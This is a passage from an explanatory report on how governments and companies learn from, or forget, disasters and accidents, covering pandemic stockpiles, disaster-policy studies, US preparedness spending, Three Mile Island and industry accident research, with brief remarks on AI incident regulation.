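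Canada's decline was slower. After SARS killed 44 people in the Toronto area, the government set up a national public health agency and stocked protective equipment. Witek and Schwartz report that spending on leases for the federal stockpile's warehouses then fell from $7.7 million in 2010–11 to $2.5 million in 2019, the year Canada threw away 2 million expired N95 masks. They also report that in late 2018 managers told a respected unit that monitored outbreaks worldwide to concentrate on domestic issues. *Canada's Decentralized "Human-Driven" Approach During the Early COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that when COVID-19 arrived, Canada found its stock inadequate and only then asked companies to make more.

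Witek and Schwartz relied heavily on news reports and acknowledge that journalists investigated the United States and Canada more closely than South Korea, so some South Korean failures may have gone unreported. Canada may also have retained more from SARS than this account implies. Ru and colleagues cite David Naylor, a Canadian expert on pandemics, who thought SARS had greatly improved the country's response.

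COVID-19 brought a larger rise in funding, then a steep fall. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research center in Seattle, estimated that aid for health worldwide rose to about $80 billion in 2021 and fell to about $39 billion in 2025, the lowest level in 15 years. These figures cover far more than preparedness. Some of the fall was inevitable because much of the peak paid for vaccines and treatment, but a fall to below the pre-pandemic level is harder to justify.

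The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, opened in 2022 to pay for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers in poorer countries. The WHO and the World Bank had estimated that preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. In its first two funding rounds, which took a little over two years, the fund awarded about $885 million, or roughly 4% of the estimated need over that period.

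The other is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. Countries could not sign it until they had agreed on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. The Assembly set a target of May 2026 for the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The United States took no part in the final talks and left the WHO in January 2026. So the main legal response to COVID-19 could not bind any country until more than six years after the virus appeared, whereas Taiwan and South Korea changed their laws soon after their outbreaks.

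### When governments prepare for a disaster that doesn't come

A country can also neglect preparation because it did too much in the last epidemic. The 2009 flu killed an estimated 284,500 people worldwide, far fewer than governments had feared. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, enough to give most of its population two each, but vaccinated fewer than one person in ten. Politicians and journalists attacked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for wasting money.

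Around that time France held about a billion surgical masks and several hundred million respirators. By early 2020 the state had little more than 100 million surgical masks and no usable stock of respirators. The criticism of 2009 probably made later ministers less willing to buy masks that might never be used, but it was not the only cause. Budgets were tight after the financial crisis, many of the masks had reached the end of their useful life, and in 2013 the government made employers responsible for respirators. *Personal protective equipment stockpile practices* still lists France among the countries that leave this duty to employers. The United States also let its stock run down, without any comparable scandal over excess, so stockpiles can be neglected even where there has been no such scandal.

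Ministers have little incentive to stockpile masks even when a stockpile is a sensible purchase. Suppose masks last five years and the yearly chance of a serious epidemic is 3%. The chance that a batch expires unused is then 0.97^5, or about 86%. A minister who buys the right number of masks will therefore usually have to explain why the state is burning them, and would usually have saved money and avoided questions by buying none.

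Hospitals can avoid much of this waste by drawing on the stock every day, because they then use old masks before they expire. New York and California now require hospitals to keep a 90-day supply of protective equipment. The rule also moves the cost out of the yearly state budget, though hospitals may press for repeal as the memory of shortages fades.

### Why some places kept their defenses

With so few cases, ruling out simple explanations is easier than proving one. The table compares the five places that rebuilt after an outbreak at home. The rates use each place's population at the time.

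| Place | Outbreak | Deaths | Deaths per million people | Years until COVID-19 | Defenses in early 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | SARS | 299 | 44 | 17 | Mostly intact |
| Singapore | SARS | 33 | 8 | 17 | Mostly intact |
| Taiwan | SARS | 73 | 3 | 17 | Mostly intact |
| Canada | SARS | 44 | 1.4 | 17 | Badly run down |
| South Korea | MERS | 38 | 0.7 | 5 | Mostly intact |

Time alone does not explain the difference. Witek and Schwartz draw on a theory that vigilance starts to fade within a year or two of a disaster and is mostly gone after ten. That fits Canada, and it would explain why South Korea was still alert after five years. But as much time had passed since SARS in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore as in Canada. Death tolls don't fully explain the difference either, since South Korea lost fewer people per million than Canada did.

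Frequent reminders are a more likely explanation. Singapore has dengue year-round and regularly sees imported cases of malaria and Zika, and East Asia had several bird flu scares after 2003. Canada had few reminders besides the mild 2009 pandemic. People similarly let their flood insurance lapse when no new flood comes. Taiwan also had reasons to stay alert that had little to do with memory. It has no seat at the WHO, so it expected little outside help, and its government distrusted what China said about outbreaks. Taiwan might have reacted quickly in 2020 even if SARS had never reached it.

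The kind of protection probably mattered too. Taiwan's power to requisition masks and South Korea's fast approval of tests are set in law, which costs little to keep and stays in force until a legislature repeals it. Canada and the United States mostly lost stockpiles, staff and program money, which somebody has to defend in every budget. There are exceptions, such as Singapore, which paid for clinics and a hospital for years. A permanent agency is not enough on its own. Canada's still existed in 2020, but an earlier change in the law had turned its chief doctor from the head of the agency into an adviser without control of its staff or budget.

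Witek and Schwartz conclude that such bodies need more independence. They suggest having these bodies answer to the legislature instead of the government of the day, or requiring a special majority to override their advice. Elected politicians would still control the money, but they also do in Taiwan and South Korea. Witek and Schwartz's best precedent comes from outside public health. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, permanent advisory councils in Alaska helped keep attention on tanker safety for two decades, during which no similar disaster occurred. Those councils watched one hazard in one place, and it is unclear whether the idea would work for a national government with many other demands on its budget.

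## Do governments spend more on prevention after a disaster?

After a disaster, governments reliably spend more on helping the victims, but only sometimes spend more on prevention. The largest comparisons of countries and cities show little general improvement in prevention, and US federal spending on it barely rose in response to damage between 1985 and 2004. A single accident can still change the rules for a whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power in 1979, but the famous cases had advantages in prompting change that most disasters lack.

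Taiwan and South Korea changed their laws after epidemics, but we can't tell how often countries reform by looking only at a few that did. Floods, storms and earthquakes are common enough to test across dozens of countries whether governments spend more on prevention after a disaster.

### How a disaster is supposed to bring reform

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the standard theory in a 1984 book on how the US government decides what to work on. Kingdon argued that a major change requires officials to see some condition as a problem, specialists to have a workable proposal ready, and the political mood to favor it, all at the same time. A *policy window* is the short period when all three hold, and someone has to attach the proposal to the problem during that period. The window closes when attention moves on, when officials feel they have done enough, or when the people who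 wanted the change leave office.

A disaster gives officials a problem to address and may improve the political mood, but they still need a proposal. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Wider background checks on gun buyers were an old idea and a bill was ready, but in April 2013 it got 54 votes in the US Senate, six short of the 60 it needed to proceed.

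Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied which events open these windows. He defined a *focusing event* as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or shows that worse harm is possible, hurts a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and officials at roughly the same time. The last condition matters because officials and companies then have no time to prepare their own account of what happened. A factory slowly poisoning a river would not qualify, and neither would the diffuse, delayed harms of AI.

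Even after a true focusing event, prevention depends on organized people pressing for it. Birkland found that Congress discussed prevention more after earthquakes than after hurricanes, partly because earthquake scientists and engineers pressed for it. No comparable group pressed for hurricane prevention, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

### Disasters and policy in 85 countries

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested the "disaster-reform hypothesis" on 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. They used countries' own progress scores under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations plan for reducing disaster losses that governments adopted in 2005. In four rounds of reports between 2007 and 2015, participating countries rated themselves on 22 activities, in areas such as early warning and public education, from 1 (minor achievement)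 to 5 (comprehensive achievement).

For each country, Nohrstedt and colleagues calculated

policy change = average score in 2011–2015 − average score in 2007–2011

They compared this with how bad the country's disasters had been in 2007–2011, measured by the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. A storm that is routine in one country can be extraordinary in another, so they divided each figure by the country's own long-term average. They calculated the averages from records of 10,976 hazard events from 1970 to 2011.

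About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, and the average gain was about 0.2 points. Countries that had just been through an unusually bad period did not gain more than the others, as we would expect if disasters drove the progress. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative on all four measures, even after Nohrstedt and colleagues accounted for income, starting scores and the type of hazard. Heavier economic losses preceded larger gains in two of the five policy areas (making disaster risk a priority and preparing to respond), but that result depended on how many years the long-term average covered.

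Some countries fit the hypothesis well. Chile suffered losses more than five times its long-term average and then reported the second-largest gain, 0.85 points. Japan's score did not change, even though the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, which caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster, raised its losses to more than three times its average.

Japan's score also shows a problem with the data. In 2012 the country replaced its nuclear regulator with a more independent one, which is the sort of reform the hypothesis predicts, but the score covers general disaster policy and did not reflect the change.

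The scores are also self-reported, so officials may have marked themselves generously. Nohrstedt and colleagues think officials had little incentive to do so, because the scheme was voluntary and no money depended on the results. They checked the reasons given for the scores in the two countries with the largest gains, Swaziland (now Eswatini) and Chile, against independent research. This could reveal exaggeration in those two countries, but not governments that did more than they reported. A disaster may even lower the scores of countries that learn from it. An official who rated the warning system a 4 may give it a 3 after a flood exposes its faults, although the system is no worse.

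The study's design also mismeasures quick reforms. Suppose a country scores 2 in its first report, suffers a flood, reforms at once and scores 3 in the next three reports. Its average rises from 2.5 in the first two reports to 3 in the last two, so the study records a gain of 0.5 points instead of 1. If the reform lapses and the last two scores fall back to 2, the study records a loss of 0.5. Because policy windows are short, the theory predicts quick reforms that later fade, but this design would count them as evidence against the theory.

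The sample is also small, and countries' gains varied with a standard deviation of about 0.45 points. If disasters added 0.2 points, as much as the average country gained over the whole period, a comparison between two halves of the sample would detect the difference only about half the time. The study is therefore good evidence that disasters do not usually transform national policy, but only weak evidence that they have no effect.

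### Disasters and measures in 549 cities

National scores might not show what happens locally. Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, matched 673 disasters with 3,604 protective measures that cities in 69 countries reported in 2018 and 2019 to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data. For each city, they counted the disasters that had struck its region in the previous five years.

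Disasters explained only a small part of the differences in the measures cities took. Deaths and the number of people affected had almost no effect. Economic losses did lead cities to take more measures against the kind of disaster that caused them, but only in countries with stable politics and officials chosen on merit. Cities also did more after recent disasters than after older ones, a fading effect that also appears in flood insurance.

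Bussell (2025) argues in *Shocks and Politics* that governments prepare for hazards when the people in power have a motive to do so and the state is able to carry out their plans. This would explain the result on stability and merit. Past exposure to hazards can create the motive but not a competent civil service. The city data can't separate these two conditions from wealth, because richer countries have more property to lose and better-run governments. Of the 229 cities in the most stable countries, 227 were in high-income countries.

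The city study also found that places with more disasters took fewer measures against other kinds of hazard, but this may come partly from the definitions. A heat plan counts as a measure against an "other" hazard only if the region has had no recent heat wave. The more disasters a region has had, the fewer kinds of hazard are left to count as "other", even if the city's plans stay the same. For the same reason, the finding that 47% of the measures dealt with a hazard that had recently struck is weak evidence that disasters prompt prevention. Cities beside rivers build flood defenses anyway, and the data do not show whether a city adopted a measure before or after its last flood.

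Some evidence points the other way. Gandhi, Kahn and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Flood Risk*, followed cities around the world and found that those with more past floods suffered less from new ones. In rich countries, dams, infrastructure and migration helped reduce the harm. Cities may therefore adapt over decades in ways that an eight-year comparison of policy scores would miss. However, some of that adaptation is people moving away, which governments can't take much credit for.

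### What the US government pays for

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) divides US federal disaster spending in each county into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million a year it spent on preparedness.

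| Three years before the election of | Relief per person | Preparedness per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

Several major disasters struck the United States between 1989 and 1994, including the Loma Prieta earthquake near San Francisco, Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake. In 2008 prices, relief spending rose roughly fivefold between the 1992 and 1996 elections, while preparedness spending rose by 11 cents a person. FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that this was partly because critics of the response to Loma Prieta and Andrew had attacked the government for failing victims afterward, so the agency concentrated on improving relief.

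The table leaves out grants to fire departments, which grew quickly after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. With those grants included, preparedness spending in the last period was $3.55 a person. Most of that money was meant for preparing for terrorism, so the attacks raised spending on prevention, but mainly to prevent the same kind of harm.

Counties with more damage received more relief money, but any increase in preparedness money was too small to distinguish from zero. A 10% rise in damage brought about 0.7% more relief and less than 0.1% more preparedness money. Comparing counties removes any rise that affected the whole country in the same period, so this result can't rule out a national rise in preparedness spending after a disaster, though the table makes a large one unlikely.

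### Do voters reward prevention?

Politicians may neglect prevention because it wins them no votes. Healy and Malhotra compared relief and preparedness spending in each county with its votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points in that county. At that rate, each additional vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

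Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters don't reward spending on preparedness. The best-supported one is that voters reward money paid directly to people. Relief paid to individuals won votes, while relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not. Most preparedness money also goes to shared needs, and the preparedness paradox makes its benefits hard to see. Two other explanations had less support. One was that voters fail to credit a president for a project that a successor finishes, but projects that began and ended within one term won no votes either. The other was that voters overlook small projects, but large ones did no better.

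The neglect seems to be expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Average damage was $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. One percent of the spending was $6.7 million, and

$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37 saved per dollar

This covers only one four-year cycle. After allowing for 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear, each later cycle's saving is worth about 68% of the one before, so the total is $7.37 × (0.68 + 0.46 + 0.31 + …), or about $15.

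Politicians and journalists often quote the $15 figure without its uncertainty. The confidence interval around the 0.105% estimate implies total savings of between about $3 and $28 per dollar spent, and even $3 would mean that the government was underinvesting. The $15 figure is also an average over projects that the government had already chosen, presumably including the most urgent ones, so the next dollar would probably save less.

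Bechtel and Mannino found no sign that direct experience of disasters shifts voters' priorities toward preparedness. In *Ready When the Big One Comes* (2021), they asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and relief. People who reported more disaster experience did not give more to preparedness, and neither did people in counties where official records showed more damage or injuries. More patient people gave slightly more, by about $2 million.

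Information increased support for preparedness more than experience did. Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen third of survey respondents that preparation could have reduced the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. These respondents gave $5.25 million more to preparedness than people without the information, who gave $44.4 million. That is a rise of about 12%, though a press release from WashU, Bechtel's university, gives 10%. The effect was about as large among people with a lot of disaster experience as among those with little, which suggests that living through a disaster had not taught them that prevention saves money. The survey measured this with one question, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

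The starting point of $44.4 million is more striking. Voters who had received no information would have put 44% of the money into preparedness, while the federal government put only 3% of its disaster spending there from 1985 to 2010, according to the same release. Some of those voters probably split the money roughly in half because they had no strong opinion, but it is hard to blame the 3% share on voters who ask for anything close to 44%.

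Later research reached similar conclusions. A national survey experiment in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) found that the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. The 2035 Initiative's brief on the research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, reports that legislators were still more willing to spend on relief, and that learning what past disasters had cost their state could make voters more supportive of preparedness. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), the researcher Nicholas Short says officials are wrong to expect no reward for prevention. He thinks a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain what it is for.

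These findings conflict with the election results less than they seem to. A voter can approve of a levee in a survey and then choose a president for other reasons. If so, a politician neither gains nor loses votes by building the levee, but gains them by sending checks after the flood. That is enough to shift spending toward relief even if no voter opposes prevention. It also means that a disaster tends to strengthen the incentive to favor relief, because it creates victims to compensate.

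### Three Mile Island

A disaster can nevertheless change the rules quickly. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but little radiation escaped.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, then tightened its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. It also expanded its resident inspector program so that every site would have at least two inspectors working there full-time. The NRC had authorized that program in 1977 and had begun placing inspectors at plants before the accident.

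The accident also followed a near miss that had changed very little. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators made the same mistake with the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors warned colleagues that the mistake could be dangerous under other conditions, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. The NRC had the authority to act in 1977 and the remedy was cheap, but the problem became urgent only after the core melted at Three Mile Island.

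### Why famous reforms mislead

Three Mile Island is memorable because reform followed. In a list of such cases, a disaster comes before every reform because only those cases were included. The list therefore can't be used to estimate how many disasters led to no reform, or how many reforms came without a disaster.

Suppose we could observe 1,000 country-years, each with or without a major disaster, and see whether an important safety reform followed.

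| | Reform followed | No reform | Chance of reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years with a major disaster | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 900 years without one | 45 | 855 | 5% |

These numbers are invented. A book about the ten reforms in the top row would make disasters look like a dependable cause of reform, although 90% of the disasters led to no reform and 45 of the 55 reforms happened without a disaster. Still, a disaster doubles the chance of reform in this example. Disasters can make reform more likely even if most of them don't lead to it, and a sample of 85 countries could easily be too small to detect a doubling from such a low level.

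Famous reforms can still suggest what helps a disaster lead to reform. Two US drug laws resemble the nuclear case. The first, passed in 1938 after the sulfanilamide disaster, required approval before sale. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress also required proof that drugs work.

In all three cases, an agency already existed. The NRC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had staff, legal powers and a relationship with the industry, so lawmakers could add to the agencies' duties instead of creating a new one during a crisis.

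They also had a remedy prepared beforehand. Some plants already had resident inspectors. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, and Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating the drug industry before thalidomide became a scandal. In Kingdon's terms, the proposals existed before the policy window opened.

Finally, investigators could identify specific causes that regulators could address with requirements. The sulfanilamide product contained a poisonous solvent. Experts still argue about the deeper cause of the Three Mile Island accident, but within months they agreed that a valve had stuck and operators had made a mistake.

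AI developers in most countries do not yet face a regulator like the NRC. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes giving a US agency advance authority to investigate serious AI incidents and then require every relevant developer to fix its safety procedures. Ortega models the proposal on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Such an agency would meet one of the three conditions before an accident. The other two, a known remedy and a clear cause, would depend on the state of the research and on the accident.

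The three conditions are a guess based on successes, so they should be tested against a case that met all of them and still went badly, such as New Orleans. After Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965, the Army Corps of Engineers was available to do the work, engineers knew how to build levees, and nobody doubted that water had caused the damage. Congress approved a large project, which the government planned to finish in 1978. The government later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the levees were still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005.

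Like Canada's mask stockpile, the levees needed new public money for years, whereas the nuclear and drug rules mostly made companies pay.

Katrina then created another opportunity for spending on prevention. Congress reorganized FEMA and provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood defenses. In 2006, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, though most of the money would go to the Central Valley, far from many voters. Experts had warned about the state's levees before Katrina, but their warnings had not won this support and a disaster in another state did, at least for one election. The supporters' ballot argument cited Katrina.

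In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, less than three years after the flood, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, and some repairs had been finished in between, so the true fall was smaller than these figures suggest.

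## Do companies learn from accidents, their own and those of others?

Companies usually become safer for a few years after a serious accident of their own. The clearest evidence that this improvement fades comes from US coal mines, where it had disappeared after about five years. An accident at another company makes each firm only slightly safer, but it affects many more firms. These findings are less certain than they look, because a common statistical method can produce the appearance of learning where none took place.

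Companies ought to learn more easily than governments do. The managers who suffer the loss also control the equipment and the training, and they don't need a vote in Congress to change a maintenance schedule. They also improve with routine practice. On the *organizational learning curve*, the cost of making something falls as a firm makes more of it, roughly as

ln(cost per unit) = a − b × ln(total units made so far)

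If b is 0.32, each doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by about 20%. Safety can follow a similar curve. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 3.8 in 1981–86. But this doesn't show that the airline learned from accidents, because aircraft also improved and pilots gained practice. To isolate the effect of accidents, researchers compare firms that have had more accidents, or more varied ones, with other firms.

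### A company's own accidents

In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997, using 1,346 accidents and incidents recorded by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator. They predicted each airline's yearly rate of accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures from its previous three years, giving events full weight if they happened one year earlier, two-thirds if two years earlier, and one-third if three years earlier. This weighting fitted the data better than using one year or the whole record, which suggests that lessons fade within about three years, although the main results changed little under other weightings.

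One more event last year lowered the rate by only about 0.04 per 100,000 departures, or 1% of the average of 4.07. The variety of causes mattered far more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories and measured variety as

D = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An airline whose four accidents all had the same cause scores 0, and one whose four accidents had four different causes scores 1.39. A rise of one standard deviation in the variety across an airline's accidents lowered its rate by about 1.7 per 100,000 departures, or 41% of the average. After accounting for variety, the number of past accidents had no detectable effect.

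An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how variety among accidents might help an airline learn. Within a year, a pilot at the airline took off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to put back the covers on two engines, which lost their oil in flight. The two accidents seemed unrelated until managers noticed that everyone involved had been hurrying, because the airline prized on-time departures. If only the de-icing accident had happened, they could have blamed the pilot.

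Madsen's (2009) coal mine study, *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, measures more directly how long the improvement lasts. BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster* reports the results, which cover 938 fatal accidents and 20,864 US mines from 1983 to 2006. After a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine was about 85% lower for two years, then rose back to normal by about five years after the accident. A minor accident cut the chance of a fatal one by 7% for a year and had no effect after that.

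Madsen points to staff turnover, which is 37% a year in mining. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only about 10% of those at the mine during the accident would still work there five years later (0.63^5). Long-serving miners probably leave less often, so the true share is higher. Still, turnover could explain much more of the forgetting in a mine than in a flooded county, where only about 5.5% of residents change each year.

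Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organizations that launch rockets forget more slowly. Their 2010 study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organizations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later, and after a year they retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. At those rates, they would retain half of what they had learned from a failure after about six years, and half of what they had learned from a success after about eight months.

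Individuals, by contrast, learn less from failure than from success, according to the review *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*. The difference may be that an organization has to investigate a crash, whereas a person can avoid thinking about a mistake. NASA did little in 2002 when insulation broke off the shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster, because the mission succeeded. The loss of Columbia to the same problem led to a major investigation and 29 recommended changes (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

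Drug makers became more cautious after serious errors, but the caution did not last. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) covers the 146 firms that introduced approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. Of these, 48 had a serious error, such as having to withdraw a drug or add a prominent warning to its label. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that these firms then applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. Their caution later declined, and new errors followed. Polidoro and colleagues blame staff turnover, new executives, pressure from investors and complacency after a period without errors.

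Some of this swing may have little to do with learning. A company whose drug the FDA has refused must usually run more tests before it can sell it, and a company that has lost a product has less money to develop others. Still, this study is the closest of these to the question of AI safety investment, because it shows firms moving effort from new products to safety and then back.

### Other companies' accidents

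Madsen found that a fatal accident at one mine lowered the chance of another at any US mine by only 2.5% to 3%, but this effect applies to thousands of mines. The sample had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so the reduction would prevent roughly one a year. A typical mine has a fatal accident only once in 250 years, so an 85% reduction at the mine that had the accident prevents about 0.003 a year (0.85 ÷ 250). Taken at face value, these figures imply that the effect on other mines prevents about 300 times as many accidents as the effect on the mine itself. Televised floods similarly have a weaker effect on each household but affect many more households.

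The effect on other mines grew stronger three or four years after the accident and then tapered off. Madsen thinks tighter regulation is the likely reason. If so, some of what looks like companies learning from each other's accidents is companies obeying new rules.

Freight railroads seem to learn from each other mainly when their accident rates are far from their targets. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They found that a railroad learned more from its own operations and accidents when its accident rate was near its target, and more from other railroads when the rate was far from it.

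In Haunschild and Sullivan's data, airlines that flew few types of plane learned from the variety of their own accidents, while large carriers with mixed fleets became safer as the whole industry gained experience. This is weak evidence that the large carriers studied other airlines' accidents, because Haunschild and Sullivan measured industry experience by the total miles that all airlines had flown, which rises every year, as do aircraft quality and the number of safety rules.

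Knowing about another company's problem is also not enough to make a company act. In 1995, British Airways recommended changes to the water deflector on Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Air France also flew Concorde but had not made those changes when one of its planes crashed in 2000.

### Would accidents have fallen anyway?

A very bad year is usually followed by a better one even if nobody learns anything, because bad years are partly bad luck. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Suppose 1,000 identical companies each average two accidents a year, and only chance makes the number vary. In a given year, about 53 of them will have five or more accidents, averaging 5.4. The next year those companies will average two again, a 63% fall with no change in safety.

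The remedy is to compare a company's accident rate with its normal rate instead of its worst year. Madsen's result holds up fairly well against this objection, because regression to the mean would only return a mine's risk to normal, whereas the risk in these mines fell far below normal and climbed back over five years. Haunschild and Sullivan instead point to their finding that past accidents of one type reduced later accidents of that type only when each had a single cause. They argue that luck would not affect single-cause accidents differently from others. Their argument is reasonable, but it defends only that one finding.

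The 85% figure is probably imprecise. If the mines that had the 938 accidents had only average risk, about seven or eight repeat accidents would be expected within two years (938 × 2 ÷ 250), and an 85% reduction would leave about one. Mines with fatal accidents are probably larger and riskier than average, so the real numbers should be higher, but the estimate still depends on a small number of expected deaths that did not happen.

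Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, found a more serious problem with much of this research. The usual method predicts whether an attempt will fail from the running totals of past successes and failures. Of the attempts an organization makes after its third failure, up to and including its fourth, only the last fails, so the failure always comes after the most successes. Even in a series of coin tosses, this method would therefore make successes appear to increase the chance of failure and, by the same logic, make failures appear to reduce it.

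Bennett and Snyder simulated 1,000 attempts with a constant 1% chance of failure, so that no learning was possible, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The usual method should have mistakenly reported an effect in about 5% of the simulations, but it did so in about half or more.

They then turned to US liver transplants. With the usual method, transplant centers seemed to learn from patients' deaths, but the effect was twice as large when the researchers replaced the real deaths with random ones. With a better method, which looked only at recent transplants, they found no learning. If a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at that center was about 70% more likely to die within a day, though the estimate is uncertain. Perhaps some centers were going through a bad period.

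Bennett and Snyder list the airline, railroad and rocket studies among those that used similar methods, but say their result does not necessarily refute those studies. The committee that gave their paper a prize in 2026 went further, saying that the flaw has "shaped an entire literature's conclusions" about how organizations learn (Academy of Management, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, 2026).

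| Industry | Learning from own accidents | Learning from others' accidents | How fast it faded | Exposure to the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Yes, mostly from varied causes | Perhaps, at large carriers | About three years | Partial, since the model counts only recent accidents |
| Railroads | Yes, near the target accident rate | Yes, far from the target | Unclear | Probably high |
| Coal mines | Strong | Slight | About five years | Not on Bennett and Snyder's list |
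| Rocket launches | Yes | Unclear | Half gone in six years | Probably high |
| Drug makers | Yes, in testing and patents | Unclear | Unclear | Low, since the study tracks effort instead of repeat errors |

The coal mine and drug studies are the most reliable, and in both, companies become more careful and then relax. The rocket result, which implies the slowest forgetting, is among the least reliable.

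### What companies spend after a scare

Managers also react to disasters that miss them. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, studied firms located near areas that a hurricane had hit. Managers at these firms temporarily held more cash and wrote more about hurricane risk in their annual and quarterly reports, although the risk to their firms had not changed. Dessaint and Matray conclude that the managers greatly overestimated the danger and that holding the extra cash was not in the firms' best interest.

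This result complicates the claim that companies spend too little until something goes wrong, because these companies spent too much on the wrong thing. Cash helps a firm survive a flood but doesn't keep the water out. An AI company alarmed by a competitor's accident might similarly hire lawyers or buy insurance, which would protect the company without making its models safer.

Investors may react similarly. *Do Banks Overreact to Disaster Risk* (2026) cites evidence that professional fund managers also respond irrationally to climate disasters in the short term, and asks whether bank lenders do too. In *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?*, Fich and Xu (2025) examined 357,649 votes by investment funds on environmental proposals at US companies to see whether a hurricane at a fund's headquarters changed how it voted. If so, a disaster can influence distant companies through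 their shareholders.

Data breaches are a closer parallel to AI incidents, because the victims are often the company's customers or patients. Few companies publish their security budgets, so there is better evidence on what security spending achieves than on how much it rises after a breach. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector*, compared spending before a breach with spending in response to one. They used data on 2,386 healthcare organizations from 2005 to 2009 to estimate the chance that an organization with no failure so far would have one next (Temple University, *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*). Johnson reports in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that hospitals that invested proactively had fewer security failures, and got more protection for their money, than those that reacted to breaches.

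The comparison favors early spending partly because of how the groups are defined. Hospitals that invest after a breach have already had one, so their systems may have been weaker or more attractive to attackers from the start. Hospitals that invest early may also be better run. New security software could even make a hospital look worse by detecting breaches it would previously have missed.

Kwon and Johnson also found that early spending was less effective when outside pressure had prompted it. One reason may be that some firms spend for show. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) argue that how much healthcare providers benefit from security measures depends on whether they adopt them symbolically or in substance. A hospital can buy monitoring software to satisfy an auditor and leave its alerts unread. Similarly, a law could require an AI company to have a safety team but could not easily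 make executives listen to it.

### What a company needs in order to learn

*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) sorts the conditions for learning into three groups. Opportunity means having information about failures and enough time to study them. Motivation means being willing to act on that information, which is harder in organizations that punish people for reporting mistakes. Ability means having the skills to find the cause and change the routine.

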